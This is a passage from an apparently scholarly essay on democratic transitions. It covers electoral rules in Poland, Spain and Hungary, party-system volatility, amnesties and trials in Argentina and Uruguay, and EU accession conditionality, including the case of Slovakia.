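The vote shares are from the first round, and the seat counts include the runoff two weeks later. The exception in the Senate was a wealthy manufacturer of feed and fertilizer who reportedly spent 200 million zlotys, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Solidarity Wins 8 of 9 Seats Open to Opposition in Polish Runoff*.

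The national list further humiliated the government. Thirty-three of its 35 candidates failed to win half the voters' approval, among them Rakowski and the interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak. They could have run in reserved districts, where only members of their own party could have opposed them, but they had considered the list safest. The law did not explain how to fill the empty seats, so the authorities changed it between the two rounds and moved the seats to reserved districts. At a meeting on June 5, party leaders spoke of "a bitter lesson," according to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Central Committee Secretariat Meeting* (1989).

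The 299 reserved seats should still have kept the communists in government, but the party itself held only 173 of them. Its two main allies, the United People's Party with 76 seats and the Democratic Party with 27, had obeyed it for decades. In August they changed sides and joined Solidarity's 161 deputies to form a majority of 264.

### Could another rule have saved them?

In *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, Kaminski (1999) argues that both sides would have accepted the single transferable vote, and that it would have left the communists critically better off. Under this system, voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota wins, and any surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. In a district with four seats, the quota is just over a fifth of the votes. A group of candidates with 25% of the votes could therefore expect to win one of the four seats, whereas under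 majority voting it would probably win none.

The size of the districts mattered as much as the voting method. Most provinces elected two senators, which would have raised the quota to just over a third of the vote, a share the government side would rarely have reached. Wiatr's single vote had a similar weakness, because if Solidarity's 65% had divided evenly between two candidates, each would have had more than the government side's 26%. Werblan wanted larger districts and thought the party would then win about 30 Senate seats. Jaruzelski later said that about 70 seats for Solidarity would have been much less of a "psychological knockout" than 99.

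By a rough calculation, the effect on the Sejm could have been greater. If the two sides had shared the 161 open seats in proportion to their first-round votes, Solidarity would have won about 124 and the government side 37. Solidarity and the two parties that defected would then have had 227 votes, four short of a majority. They might have found four more, since Solidarity had endorsed 55 government-side candidates in the runoff, 21 of them communists. But the communists would at least have had a real chance of choosing the prime minister.

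Kubiak (1997), in *Dlaczego w 1989 roku zdecydowano się na ordynację większościową?*, doubts that a different voting rule would have stopped or seriously delayed the communists' fall. Kubiak, who had been a member of the party's Central Committee and took part in the round table, argues that a calculation made afterward cannot show what else would have changed along with the rule. He adds that both sides wanted majority voting. Solidarity's strength lay more in the movement and in Wałęsa than in individual candidates, and the negotiators meant the law to serve for only one election. His objection is a good reason not to say that a voting rule alone ended communism in Poland, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that the communists gave away seats they could have kept.

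Estonia's communists were more cautious. Rein Taagepera, an Estonian-born elections expert working in California, had published long newspaper articles on voting systems in Estonia in 1988. The communists knew that their party's name was a handicap, so they refused to accept party lists, while the opposition wanted proportional results. The two sides compromised on the single transferable vote for the 1990 election.

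### Other parties that guessed wrong

Polish parties continued to misjudge how their own election rules would affect them. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, explain changes to Poland's election law between 1989 and 2001 as attempts by parties to win more seats. But Kaminski (2002), in *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?*, finds that these attempts hardly benefited parties between 1989 and 1993. Parties backed the law that would have given them the most seats about as often as they backed the next best one. A 2005 Russian version of the study attributes the failures to poor expertise, biased polls, changes in voters' preferences and the arrival of new parties, but finds that parties became much better at manipulation over time.

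The clearest example is Poland's 1993 election. The country's first fully free Sejm, elected in 1991, was badly fragmented, and its largest party had won only 12.3% of the vote. Parties descended from Solidarity were strong in the parliament that then required parties to win at least 5% of the vote, and coalitions 8%, to enter the Sejm. Many of those parties fell short in 1993. Together, the communists' successor and the former United People's Party won 65.9% of the seats with 35.8% of the vote.

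In Hungary, the reform communists wanted most seats to come from single-member districts, where they expected well-known local figures to do well. Several opposition groups preferred party lists. The negotiators combined the two, with 176 district seats and 210 list seats. In 1990 the communists' successor party won only one district seat, and its other 32 seats came from the lists that these opposition groups had preferred.

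Some parties did not try to win as many seats as possible. Czechoslovakia's Civic Forum would probably have won an overwhelming victory under majority voting in 1990, but it accepted proportional rules that let weaker parties into parliament. Winning parties can also make such concessions out of prudence, if they expect to be weaker later.

Oppositions and outside observers misread voters too. Argentina's Peronists had never lost a free presidential election before the Radical candidate, Raúl Alfonsín, beat them in 1983 with nearly 52% of the vote. In East Germany, many people expected the Social Democrats to win in March 1990, but they got 22%, and an alliance led by the Christian Democrats got 48%. These surprises support part of Przeworski's argument, that transitions often go further than rulers intend because rulers make mistakes. Hayden reaches the same conclusion about Poland's communists,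 who she finds had rational aims but poor information. Colomer had argued that reformers inside a regime may look further ahead.

### Spain's small provinces

Suárez's reformers benefited more from their election rules, although they did not choose them freely. The left wanted proportional representation. Many conservatives in Franco's legislature wanted majority voting, and in 1976 they accepted proportional representation for the lower house only on the condition that the rules limit how many parties could win seats. The government's decree of March 1977 made each of the 50 provinces a district with at least three seats, and barred any party with less than 3% of a province's vote from winning seats there. The North African cities of Ceuta and Melilla elected one deputy each.

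The decree allocated each province's seats by the *D'Hondt formula*. Under this formula, officials divide each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and give the seats to the highest results. Suppose a province with five seats had voted as the whole country did in 1977.

| Party | Votes ÷ 1 | Votes ÷ 2 | Votes ÷ 3 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD (Suárez's party) | 34.4 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 3 |
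| Socialists | 29.3 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 2 |
| Communists | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Alianza Popular | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0 |

The five highest results are 34.4, 29.3, 17.2, 14.7 and 11.5, so the two largest parties win all five seats. The Communists would win a seat only in a province with at least seven, and Alianza Popular only in one with at least nine. The average province had about seven seats. Madrid and Barcelona each had more than 30, and the distribution of seats there was much more proportional.

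The rules also gave rural voters extra weight. A deputy from Madrid represented nearly four times as many people as a deputy from Soria, a thinly populated province in the interior. The UCD was strong in provinces like Soria, while the left did best in cities and industrial areas.

| Party in June 1977 | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | 34.4% | 165 | 47.1% |
| Socialists (PSOE) | 29.3% | 118 | 33.7% |
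| Communists | 9.3% | 20 | 5.7% |
| Alianza Popular | 8.2% | 16 | 4.6% |
| Popular Socialists | 4.5% | 6 | 1.7% |
| Democratic Pact for Catalonia | 2.8% | 11 | 3.1% |
| Basque Nationalists | 1.6% | 8 | 2.3% |
| Others | 9.9% | 6 | 1.7% |

Small parties suffered only if their voters were scattered. The Catalan list won far fewer votes than the Popular Socialists but almost twice as many seats, because all its support was in four provinces.

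Strict proportionality would have given the UCD about 120 deputies. The 45 extra seats strengthened its position when the parties wrote the constitution. Together, the UCD and Alianza Popular held 181 of the 350 seats, a majority, so the UCD could threaten to turn to the right whenever it bargained with the left. Under strict proportionality, the two parties would have held only about 149.

Alianza Popular had naturally attracted supporters of majority voting, and its leaders had expected a much better result. With 8% of the vote spread across the country, the party might have won almost nothing under the majority system it preferred. The Polish communists made a similar mistake, but in Spain the need to compromise protected Alianza Popular from the consequences.

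The rules protected the UCD only briefly. It won again in 1979 but then split over divorce law, regional autonomy and its own leadership, and Suárez left to found another party. In the October 1982 election its vote collapsed to 6.8%, which brought only 11 seats because the system that had favored it as the largest party put small parties at a disadvantage. The election rules have long outlasted the party, partly because the 1978 constitution requires proportional representation by province.

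### Did founding elections freeze party systems?

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan observed in 1967 that most Western European party systems still reflected the social divisions of the 1920s. Parties had organized around conflicts between church and state, center and periphery, town and country, and owners and workers. When nearly all adults gained the vote, the existing parties recruited the new voters and left little room for later rivals. Lipset and Rokkan described these party systems as frozen. If founding elections have the same effect in new democracies, the parties that do well in them should keep dominating for decades.

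The usual measure of electoral volatility is the *Pedersen index*, which is based on how much each party's share of the vote changes between two elections. Analysts add up the changes, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by two, because every point one party gains is a point that others lose. The index runs from 0, if no party's share changes, to 100, if entirely different parties win all the votes. Spain's 1982 election produced a high score.

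| Party | 1979 | 1982 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | 34.8% | 6.8% | 28.0 |
| Socialists | 30.4% | 48.1% | 17.7 |
| Alianza Popular and allies | 6.1% | 26.4% | 20.3 |
| Communists | 10.8% | 4.0% | 6.8 |
| Suárez's new party | – | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| Others | 17.9% | 11.8% | 6.1 |

The changes add up to 81.8, so the index is about 41. Uruguay's index between 1971 and 1984 was only about 5, even though more than a decade of dictatorship separated the two elections. Uruguayans went back to the same three parties, which were well established long before the transition.

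Eleanor Powell and Joshua Tucker separate electoral volatility caused by voters moving among existing parties from volatility caused by parties appearing or disappearing. In Spain in 1982, the only new party listed separately won 2.9% of the vote. Half of that, about 1.5 points, counts as volatility from new parties, and nearly all the rest of Spain's 41-point total came from voters moving among existing parties. Powell and Tucker found that new and disappearing parties accounted for most of the volatility in the former communist countries. Voters there could not easily reward or punish a party for its record if it no longer existed at the next election.

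The result also depends on what counts as a new party. Kaminski notes that counting one new coalition in Moldova as a newcomer raises the index for seats between 1994 and 1998 to its maximum, as if every party in parliament had been replaced. Parties in Eastern Europe merge and change their names often enough for such decisions to affect comparisons between regions.

Four countries show how differently party systems developed.

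| Country | Lasting pattern | When it began | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Socialists and center-right as the two largest parties | 1975, the founding election | Chega overtook the Socialists in seats in 2025 |
| Spain | Socialists against conservatives | 1982, the third election | Two newcomers won about a third of the vote in 2015 |
| Chile | Center-left coalition against right-wing coalition | 1989, the founding election | Neither coalition reached the presidential runoff in 2021 |
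| Poland | Law and Justice against Civic Platform | 2005, the fifth fully free parliamentary election | Still in place at the 2025 presidential election |

Portugal comes closest to a freeze. The two parties that won the most votes in 1975 dominated for fifty years, perhaps helped by the ties they built to unions and other groups during the revolution. Chega grew from 1.3% of the vote in 2019 to 22.8% in 2025. But in February 2026 a former Socialist leader, António José Seguro, beat Chega's André Ventura by about two to one in the presidential runoff, so one of the founding parties can still win a national election.

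In Spain the party that had led the transition disappeared within six years, and a stable system formed without it. The Socialists and the conservative Popular Party together won 84% of the vote in 2008. After the financial crisis and a series of corruption scandals, their combined share fell to 45% in April 2019. It recovered to 65% in July 2023. By then Ciudadanos, one of the newcomers of 2015, had stopped running in national elections. Greece had a sharper version of the same crisis, and its two main parties, both founded in 1974, fell from 77% of the vote in 2009 to 32% in May 2012.

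Chile's party system was stable partly because its binomial electoral rules left little room for a third coalition. Juan Pablo Luna and David Altman described its parties in 2011 as "uprooted but stable," because the same parties kept winning while fewer and fewer Chileans identified with them. The weakness of those ties became visible in the 2025 presidential election, when the old center-left parties backed a Communist, Jeannette Jara, and the traditional right's candidate came fifth in the first round with about 12%.

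Poland's founding election did not settle its party system. Solidarity broke up within about two years. In 2001, three parties founded that year won 30% of the vote between them, and an alliance of Solidarity's successors lost all 201 seats it had won in 1997. Two of the new parties, Law and Justice and Civic Platform, have come first and second in every parliamentary election since 2005, and their candidates faced each other in the presidential runoff of June 2025.

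Mainwaring and Edurne Zoco compared old and new democracies in 2007 and found that electoral volatility depended more on when a democracy began than on how long it had lasted. Countries that democratized later had less stable party systems, even after several elections. Mainwaring and Zoco suggest that early parties won lasting loyalty by fighting for people's right to vote and organizing their daily lives, whereas politicians in later democracies could reach voters through television without building such organizations. This does not easily explain the rapid breakup of Poland's Solidarity, which had fought for people's rights and once had millions of members. The Polish parties with the longest continuous histories descend from the communist party and its rural ally, which lost in 1989.

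## Amnesties and trials: Argentina, Uruguay and the cross-national record

The commitment problem is acute for amnesties, because opposition leaders who promise departing officers immunity cannot bind later judges and voters. The amnesties in Spain and Brazil have largely held, but Chile's courts began setting aside the country's amnesty eight years after the generals left power. Argentina and Uruguay make a closer comparison. They are neighbors, and their military regimes cooperated in hunting down opponents and ended within fifteen months of each other. Uruguay's officers negotiated a deal before leaving power, while Argentina's left without one.

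### Argentina: collapse without a bargain

Argentina's armed forces lost the Falklands War in June 1982. The navy and air force then quit the junta for several months and left the army to govern alone. Since the parties would not accept the generals' terms, the officers decreed an amnesty for themselves five weeks before the election of October 1983. The Peronist candidate said the amnesty's legal effects could not be undone. Raúl Alfonsín promised to repeal it, won the election, and had Congress annul it that December.

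Alfonsín's stated aim was "not mainly punishment, but prevention" (quoted in Sikkink 2009, *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecution for Transitional Countries*). He wanted to try the commanders who had given the orders and the men who had exceeded their orders, but spare those who had only obeyed. In September 1984, a truth commission reported 8,960 documented disappearances and about 340 secret detention centers. It said the real number of victims was higher, and human rights groups estimate 30,000.

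In 1985 a civilian court tried nine former junta members and heard more than 800 witnesses. It acquitted four and convicted five.

| Commander | Sentence, December 1985 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Jorge Videla, army | Life | Pardon in 1990, new life sentence in 2010, death in prison in 2013 |
| Emilio Massera, navy | Life | Pardon in 1990, later unfit for trial, death in 2010 |
| Roberto Viola, army | 17 years | Pardon in 1990, death in 1994 |
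| Armando Lambruschini, navy | 8 years | Pardon in 1990, death in 2004 |
| Orlando Agosti, air force | 4½ years | Release in 1989, death in 1997 |

No unit rebelled over the trial of these retired men, but trouble started when cases reached officers who still commanded troops. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop Law, which gave courts 60 days to bring charges and barred new cases after that. The law backfired because victims and judges hurried to beat the deadline, and several hundred officers were soon under investigation.

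In April 1987 an officer refused to appear in court, and others seized an army school outside Buenos Aires in support. Huge crowds turned out to defend the government, but few army units were willing to move against the rebels. Alfonsín persuaded the rebels to surrender, and in June Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which presumed that lower-ranking officers had only followed orders. Two more revolts followed in 1988. Carlos Menem, who became president in 1989, pardoned more than 200 officers that October. In December 1990 loyal troops crushed a fourth revolt, in which more than a dozen people died. Menem pardoned the junta leaders a few weeks later.

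The rebels did not try to seize the government. They wanted an end to the trials, and they largely got it.

The protection lasted about fifteen years, but the Due Obedience Law never covered the theft of babies born to prisoners, and a judge used this gap to have Videla arrested again in 1998. Foreign courts added pressure, as when a Spanish court sentenced the Argentine navy officer Adolfo Scilingo to 640 years in prison in 2005. *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America* (Sikkink and Walling 2007) suggests that such cases encourage governments to reopen trials at home, since both they and the accused usually want to avoid a trial abroad.

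Congress annulled the two laws in August 2003, and the Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in 2005. The court had already ruled in 2004 that there is no time limit on prosecuting crimes against humanity, and in 2007 it struck down pardons for officers, according to La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026).

Trials resumed in 2006. By June 16, 2026, courts had convicted 1,245 people and acquitted 250, according to *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (2026) by the Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad, the federal prosecutors' office that handles these cases. Of the 3,902 people prosecutors had investigated, 1,791 were dead and only 519 were in detention, 440 of them under house arrest.

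Little time remains for new cases to have much effect. In November 2026 a court in Mar del Plata sentenced fifteen men to life for crimes against 119 victims, but all fifteen had already received life sentences in earlier trials (APFDigital, *Mar del Plata*, 2026). *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions* (Grainger, 2026) reports slow courts and criticism from President Javier Milei's government.

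### Uruguay: a promise nobody wrote down

Uruguay's commanders were in a stronger position in 1984. They had lost a constitutional plebiscite in 1980 and faced large protests in 1983, but they had not lost a war, and the army remained united. At the Naval Club in Montevideo they agreed on elections with the Colorado Party, the left-wing Broad Front and the small Civic Union. The National Party stayed away because the officers would not let its leader, Wilson Ferreira, run for president. The two sides approved a text separately on August 3, without signing a joint agreement, and the government then issued the text as a decree. It gave the armed forces some temporary powers but did not mention prosecutions.

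Uruguayans have argued ever since about whether the negotiators promised immunity. Participants from the Colorado Party and the Broad Front denied making a promise, while Ferreira's party suspected a tacit one. The army behaved as if it had been promised immunity. Its commander, Hugo Medina, had led the military side at the Naval Club. When judges began summoning officers in 1986, he kept the summonses in his safe.

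Parliament passed the expiry law on December 22, 1986, when a clash between the courts and the army seemed close. The law declared that the state's power to punish soldiers and police for crimes committed before March 1985 had expired, and attributed this to "the logic of the events" that had followed the 1984 agreement. Many of the votes came from Ferreira's National Party, which had rejected the pact. The Broad Front had joined the pact but voted against the law. The law's wording is poor evidence of what the negotiators had promised, since it suited both the Colorados and the National Party to say that the pact had left them no choice.

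Opponents of the law collected signatures from a quarter of the electorate to force a referendum. In April 1989 about 56% voted to keep the law and 41% to repeal it. Most voters in Montevideo favored repeal, but the rest of the country outvoted them. Some people may have voted to keep the law more out of fear of the army than support for impunity, since Argentina had just had three military revolts.

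The second vote is harder to explain by fear. In October 2009, almost 25 years after the military left power, about 48% of voters supported annulling the law, just short of the majority required. There was no "no" ballot, so everyone who did not put a "yes" slip in the envelope counted as opposed, including people who had not thought about it. Six days earlier, the Supreme Court had found the law unconstitutional in a single case.

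In February 2011 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in a case brought by the family of María Claudia García de Gelman. Agents had abducted her in Buenos Aires in 1976 while she was pregnant and taken her to Montevideo. She gave birth there and disappeared, and a police officer's family raised her daughter. The court held that the expiry law had no legal effect, and that the two popular votes did not change this because a majority cannot remove victims' rights by vote. That October, parliament restored the state's power to prosecute. In 2013 Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down parts of the new law as retroactive, which gave defendants further grounds for delay.

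A few cases had gone ahead earlier, because the expiry law let the president decide which crimes it covered. Presidents had used this power to shelve cases until Tabaré Vázquez, who took office in 2005, began to exclude some crimes from the law's protection. Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, was sentenced to 25 years in 2009 for killings of Uruguayans in Argentina. Observatorio Luz Ibarburu's *Condenados* (2024), a monitoring group's list, also includes Mario Aguerrondo, who received 12 years in 2023 over torture at a secret prison. The same group's *Informe del OLI sobre algunos números sobre los procesos penales* describes the process as slow, with few convictions.

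Skaar (2010) explained Uruguay's lag behind Argentina and Chile mainly by judicial reform. The president's control over cases and the two referendums probably mattered too. As in Spain and Brazil, the guarantee outlasted the army's ability to defend it, but in Uruguay voters helped keep it in place.

### What the statistical studies found

Researchers call trials, amnesties, truth commissions and similar policies *transitional justice*. In *Trials and Errors* (2003), Snyder and Vinjamuri make the best-known case for bargains. They argue that trials "work best when they are needed least", because a country needs a stable political coalition and working institutions before it can enforce the law against powerful people. An amnesty may be necessary to get them. If potential *spoilers*, meaning people able to wreck the new order, are still strong, trials may provoke more violence.

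Snyder and Vinjamuri's evidence is mostly about wars. They reviewed 32 civil wars from 1989 to 2003 and compared each country's policy with trends in its scores for democracy and civil liberties. They classed nine cases as broadly successful. Five of these had a formal or informal amnesty and four did not, which is weak evidence for amnesties. They call the measure blunt and rely more on their reading of individual conflicts. On Argentina, they suggest that the trials were arguably unnecessary as a deterrent, because military defeat and economic failure had already discredited the junta, and that demands for more trials risked a coup.

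Sikkink and Walling tested such warnings in Latin America. They counted the years in which each country had criminal proceedings over past abuses. To measure repression, they used the Political Terror Scale, which covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment and runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For 14 countries with at least two years of proceedings, they compared the average score in the five years before the first trial with the average in the ten years after it.

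| Countries | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| All 14 | 0.6 |
| Seven with eight or more years of trials | 0.9 |
| Seven with six or fewer | 0.3 |

Scores improved in 11 countries and worsened in Haiti, Mexico and Venezuela. The region had three coups after trials began there in 1978, and Sikkink and Walling found that trials had provoked none of them. They also found that 15 of the 16 countries with amnesties held trials anyway, often many years later. These late trials contradict Huntington's claim that in new democracies "justice comes quickly or it does not come at all."

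The improvement in the scores is much weaker evidence that trials reduce repression. Argentina's first trials began in 1983, so comparing its scores before and after trials means comparing a dictatorship with a democracy. Sikkink and Walling acknowledge that democratization probably explains much of the change and claim only that trials did no visible harm. They point to Brazil, which had held no trials and whose score worsened from 3.2 to 4.1 after 1985, but one country is not enough to separate the effect of trials from that of democratization.

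Sikkink later reported a wider comparison in a newspaper article quoted by the political science site Good Authority. Of 100 countries that had a transition between 1980 and 2004, 48 held at least one prosecution. With other factors held constant, those 48 became less repressive than the rest.

Olsen, Payne and Reiter (2010), in *The Justice Balance*, took a position between the two camps. They found that human rights and democracy improved in countries that combined trials with amnesties, with or without a truth commission, while truth commissions alone were associated with worse results. They reasoned that an amnesty calms the people who could overthrow the government, while trials of others show that some crimes will be punished.

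All three then joined Sikkink and others on a larger study, which did not support the idea that the combination works better. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi et al. 2019) followed 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Sixty-six of the new regimes prosecuted state agents, 41 had an amnesty covering them, 28 had both, and 32 had neither. The study compared each country with itself over time. It also weighted the cases to make countries with and without trials more alike in earlier abuses, judicial independence, neighbors' use of trials, and whether the old regime had ended in a rupture.

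The outcomes were measured on two scales from 0 to 8, on which higher scores mean better protection of human rights. One covers killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. The other covers civil and political rights, such as free speech and free elections.

| Change | Scale | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more prosecutions | Freedom from state violence | +0.3 |
| Ten more guilty verdicts | Freedom from state violence | +0.6 |
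| One more amnesty | Civil and political rights | +0.14 |
| Civil war, for comparison | Freedom from state violence | −1.4 |

Amnesties had no clear effect on state violence, and prosecutions did not improve civil and political rights. Combining the two brought no extra benefit for either outcome. Prosecutions did not lead to more mass killing of civilians in the short term. In transitions that involved civil war, amnesties may have reduced such killing, but the evidence is weak.

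The amnesty result is hard to interpret because the study counts laws and pardons. It counts eight amnesties in Argentina between 1983 and 1990, several of which the government issued because the previous one had failed to satisfy the officers or stop the courts. Dancy and colleagues acknowledge that repeated amnesties may reflect deep conflict over the issue. A country where people can argue openly about impunity may pass more amnesties and also score well on free speech, without the amnesties causing the good score.

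### Did trials endanger democracy?

Countries able to hold trials may already have been at lower risk of a coup. In *Truth commissions, trials—or nothing?* (1999), Skaar found, across about 30 transitions, that the choice of policy depended largely on the strength of public demands for justice relative to the outgoing regime's demands for impunity. A weak army makes trials more likely and coups less likely, so a simple comparison of countries with and without trials will make trials look harmless. Snyder and Vinjamuri add that prudent politicians hold back from trials when they expect a violent reaction, which keeps the most dangerous trials out of the data. Dancy and colleagues' weighting for rupture partly addresses this problem, but they had no direct measure of how easily the army could have returned to power.

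There is also a bias in the other direction. Sikkink and Walling found that the Latin American countries with the worst past abuses held the most trials, which can make trials look as if they lead to repression.

Argentina provides some evidence from within one country. Its trials of retired commanders in 1985 caused no revolt. Its cases against serving officers in 1987 did, but more than a thousand convictions since 2006 have not. The danger seems to have come from prosecuting large numbers of men who still commanded troops. Even then democracy survived, although the government gave up most of the prosecutions. Uruguay avoided a similar confrontation by giving way first, so nobody can know whether its army would have carried out its implied threat.

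### Safety, delay and later bargains

The amnesties in Argentina and Uruguay gave officers uncertain protection that was most valuable to the oldest men. For an officer in his fifties, a delay of twenty years may be almost as good as immunity. Viola died a free man nearly a decade before Congress annulled Argentina's amnesty laws, and almost half of the people Argentine prosecutors have investigated are now dead. Videla, however, died in prison, and younger officers had more to lose from the reversal.

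Breaking amnesty promises could make rulers elsewhere cling to power. Snyder and Vinjamuri warned in 2003 that legal efforts to override amnesties, including Argentina's, had eroded their credibility, but they did not test whether this made later rulers less willing to leave. By the time Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2005, South America had no military governments left that the ruling might have discouraged from giving up power. Vinjamuri (2017) still favors compromises that offer a reasonable prospect of peace, provided the people most affected by the violence strongly support them.

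In her 2010 book *Skeletons in the Closet*, the political scientist Monika Nalepa examined why rulers believe these promises. She argued that communists in Eastern Europe could trust opposition leaders who feared that the secret police had recruited informers within the opposition, because opening the files would have hurt both sides. The promise weakened when newer parties with fewer informers gained influence and passed *lustration* laws, which expose former collaborators or bar them from office.

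Breaking the promise also had benefits. Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that exposing collaborators stops the old elite from blackmailing elected politicians for policy concessions.

In a 2018 article, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric found more direct evidence that the risk of prosecution can deter leaders from leaving. Before Pinochet's arrest in 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as other leaders to go into exile. Afterward, they were about six times less likely than other leaders to do so. A ruler with nowhere safe to go has more reason to fight on. But the study concerns exile and foreign courts, and a general deciding whether to trust an amnesty at home may care more about his own army's future strength than about what happened to officers in Argentina.

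## European accession as an outside guarantee

Negotiators in southern and Eastern Europe could hope for help from abroad, whereas Uruguay's officers could rely only on their own strength, and later on their country's voters, to protect the immunity they expected. The European Economic Community, which later became part of the European Union, made membership depend on democratic rules, a policy known as *accession conditionality*. Overthrowing a new democracy would therefore put the country's membership, or its chance of joining, at risk, although European governments did not enforce the terms of particular pacts.

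### How membership can make promises credible

Membership in the European Community brings access to a large market, development money, the right to work in other member states and a vote on European laws. Dictatorships cannot join. Anyone who overthrows democracy in a country that belongs to the Community, or hopes to join it, puts these benefits at risk, and each party knows that its rivals face the same risk.

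The guarantee supports a bargain only if it binds the new government as well as the old elite. Suppose officers would gain 15 from a coup, and a left-wing government would gain 10 from seizing its opponents' property and banning their parties. If membership is worth 20 to each side and the Community would withdraw it in either case, neither side gains by breaking the bargain. But if the Community punished only coups, property owners could no longer use the threat of a coup to restrain the government.

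The Community's founding treaty let members choose between public and private ownership. But its rules on competition, subsidies and trade limited how far a government could close off or control the economy, so business owners had less reason to want a military veto. Portugal removed its constitutional ban on selling nationalized companies in 1989, three years after it joined.

### From the Birkelbach report to the 2004 enlargement

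The Community's parliamentary assembly unanimously adopted a statement of entry conditions in December 1961. In *Report by Willi Birkelbach on the political and institutional aspects of accession* (1962), Birkelbach, a German Social Democrat, set out geographic, economic and political requirements, under which governments without democratic legitimacy could not expect to join.

Spain asked for an association agreement a few weeks after the report appeared. The Community refused after trade unionists and members of its assembly drew attention to Franco's repression, according to *Membership Eligibility in a Europe of Parliamentary Democracies, 1962–1969*. But the assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a separate organization, favored exploring an economic deal in *Possibility of some form of economic agreement between Spain and the EEC* (1962), though it said that a political association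 would require constitutional changes. Franco got a trade agreement in 1970, so exclusion did not mean economic isolation.

The Community recognized Turkey as a possible member in 1963, after the country restored its democratic institutions, and froze Greece's association agreement after the coup of 1967. Neither decision was decisive. The Greek colonels stayed in power for seven years and fell because of the Cyprus crisis, while Turkey's officers intervened again in 1971 and 1980.

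Greece applied to join the European Community within a year of the junta's fall. In 1976 the European Commission, its executive, recommended a long preparatory period on economic grounds, but the member governments overruled it, partly to support Greek democracy. In 1978 the governments declared that representative democracy in each member state was an essential part of membership.

| Country | Founding election | Application | Entry |
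|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | November 1974 | June 1975 | January 1981 |
| Portugal | April 1975 | March 1977 | January 1986 |
| Spain | June 1977 | July 1977 | January 1986 |
| Hungary | March 1990 | March 1994 | May 2004 |
| Poland | October 1991 (fully free) | April 1994 | May 2004 |
| Slovakia | June 1990 (in Czechoslovakia) | June 1995 | May 2004 |
| Romania | May 1990 | June 1995 | January 2007 |

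All seven countries joined at least six years after their founding elections. Leaders in Spain and Portugal made their main bargains while membership was only a prospect, and Spain was still negotiating its entry when Tejero seized parliament in 1981. But most major parties wanted to join. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) finds that parliamentary speeches in both countries showed broad support for Europe, and that democracy and accession gradually came to mean the same thing in meeting records.

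EU leaders made the conditions for membership more explicit at Copenhagen in June 1993. Applicants needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. They also needed a market economy able to withstand competition, and the capacity to apply EU law. Eight former communist countries joined in 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta.

### Did outside influence start the transitions?

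O'Donnell and Schmitter concluded that domestic factors mattered most, because every transition they studied began with divisions inside the regime. Geoffrey Pridham replied in 1991 that scholars had forgotten the international context. Laurence Whitehead, who had worked with O'Donnell and Schmitter on the same project, went further in 1996, estimating that nearly two-thirds of the democracies existing in 1990 owed their origins at least partly to outside imposition or intervention. His count includes Allied occupation after the Second World War and decolonization, so it does not show that the prospect of European accession starts transitions.

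Whitehead also distinguished between *contagion*, in which democracy spreads between neighbors; *control*, in which a foreign power promotes or imposes it; and *consent*, in which domestic groups want it and draw on outside support. Accession combines control and consent, because the EU sets conditions but a country must want to join.

The southern European record supports O'Donnell and Schmitter's view that transitions begin for mainly domestic reasons. Exclusion from the European Community did not remove Franco or the Greek colonels. Critics who give outside influence more weight are more convincing about the years that followed, when parties had to decide whether to keep the new rules, as Schmitter later conceded.

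### Attraction, pressure and Slovakia

Vachudova (2001) introduced a distinction between *passive* and *active leverage* in a study of six post-communist applicants. Passive leverage is the attraction of the EU's markets and institutions, which exists even if the EU does nothing. Active leverage is the deliberate use of entry conditions to change how a government behaves. Spaventa (2007), reviewing Vachudova's later book, *Europe Undivided*, complains that she never clearly defined active leverage. The distinction is still useful because attraction alone was not enough to change how nationalist governments behaved. All six governments said they wanted to join, but the nationalist ones put their chances at risk through ethnic politics and corruption.

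Slovakia is the best-known case of active leverage. Vladimír Mečiar returned as prime minister in December 1994. In 1995 kidnappers took the president's son to Austria, and investigators suspected the secret service. The following year the ruling parties expelled a deputy from parliament after he left Mečiar's party. In May 1997 the interior ministry spoiled a referendum by leaving a question about direct presidential elections off the ballot.

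In July 1997 the Commission reported that Slovakia failed the political conditions. It also required applicants to meet those conditions before negotiations could open, but allowed them several more years to meet the economic ones. That December EU leaders invited five post-communist countries, but not Slovakia, to begin talks.

Mečiar's party still came first in the September 1998 election, with 27% of the vote and 43 of the 150 seats, but it and its remaining ally together had only 57. Four opposition parties won the other 93 and formed a government under Mikuláš Dzurinda that included the Hungarian minority's party. In December 1999 EU leaders agreed to open negotiations with Slovakia, which caught up with its neighbors in time to join in 2004.

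Exclusion gave parties that disagreed about much else a shared goal and a promise to offer voters. In *Complying with the European Union's Democratic Conditionality*, Pridham (1999) also examined these parties' links with sister parties abroad. In a later study of Slovakia and four other countries, Vachudova explicitly declines to argue that the wish to join the EU changed how people voted. Mečiar looked likely to lose office anyway. A civic campaign had encouraged people to vote, and turnout rose from 76% in 1994 to 84%. Mečiar had also changed the election law to hurt opposition coalitions, which led five parties to register as one. The EU's influence is easier to see in the new coalition's actions and its reasons for staying together than in the vote.

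### Does the guarantee outlast entry?

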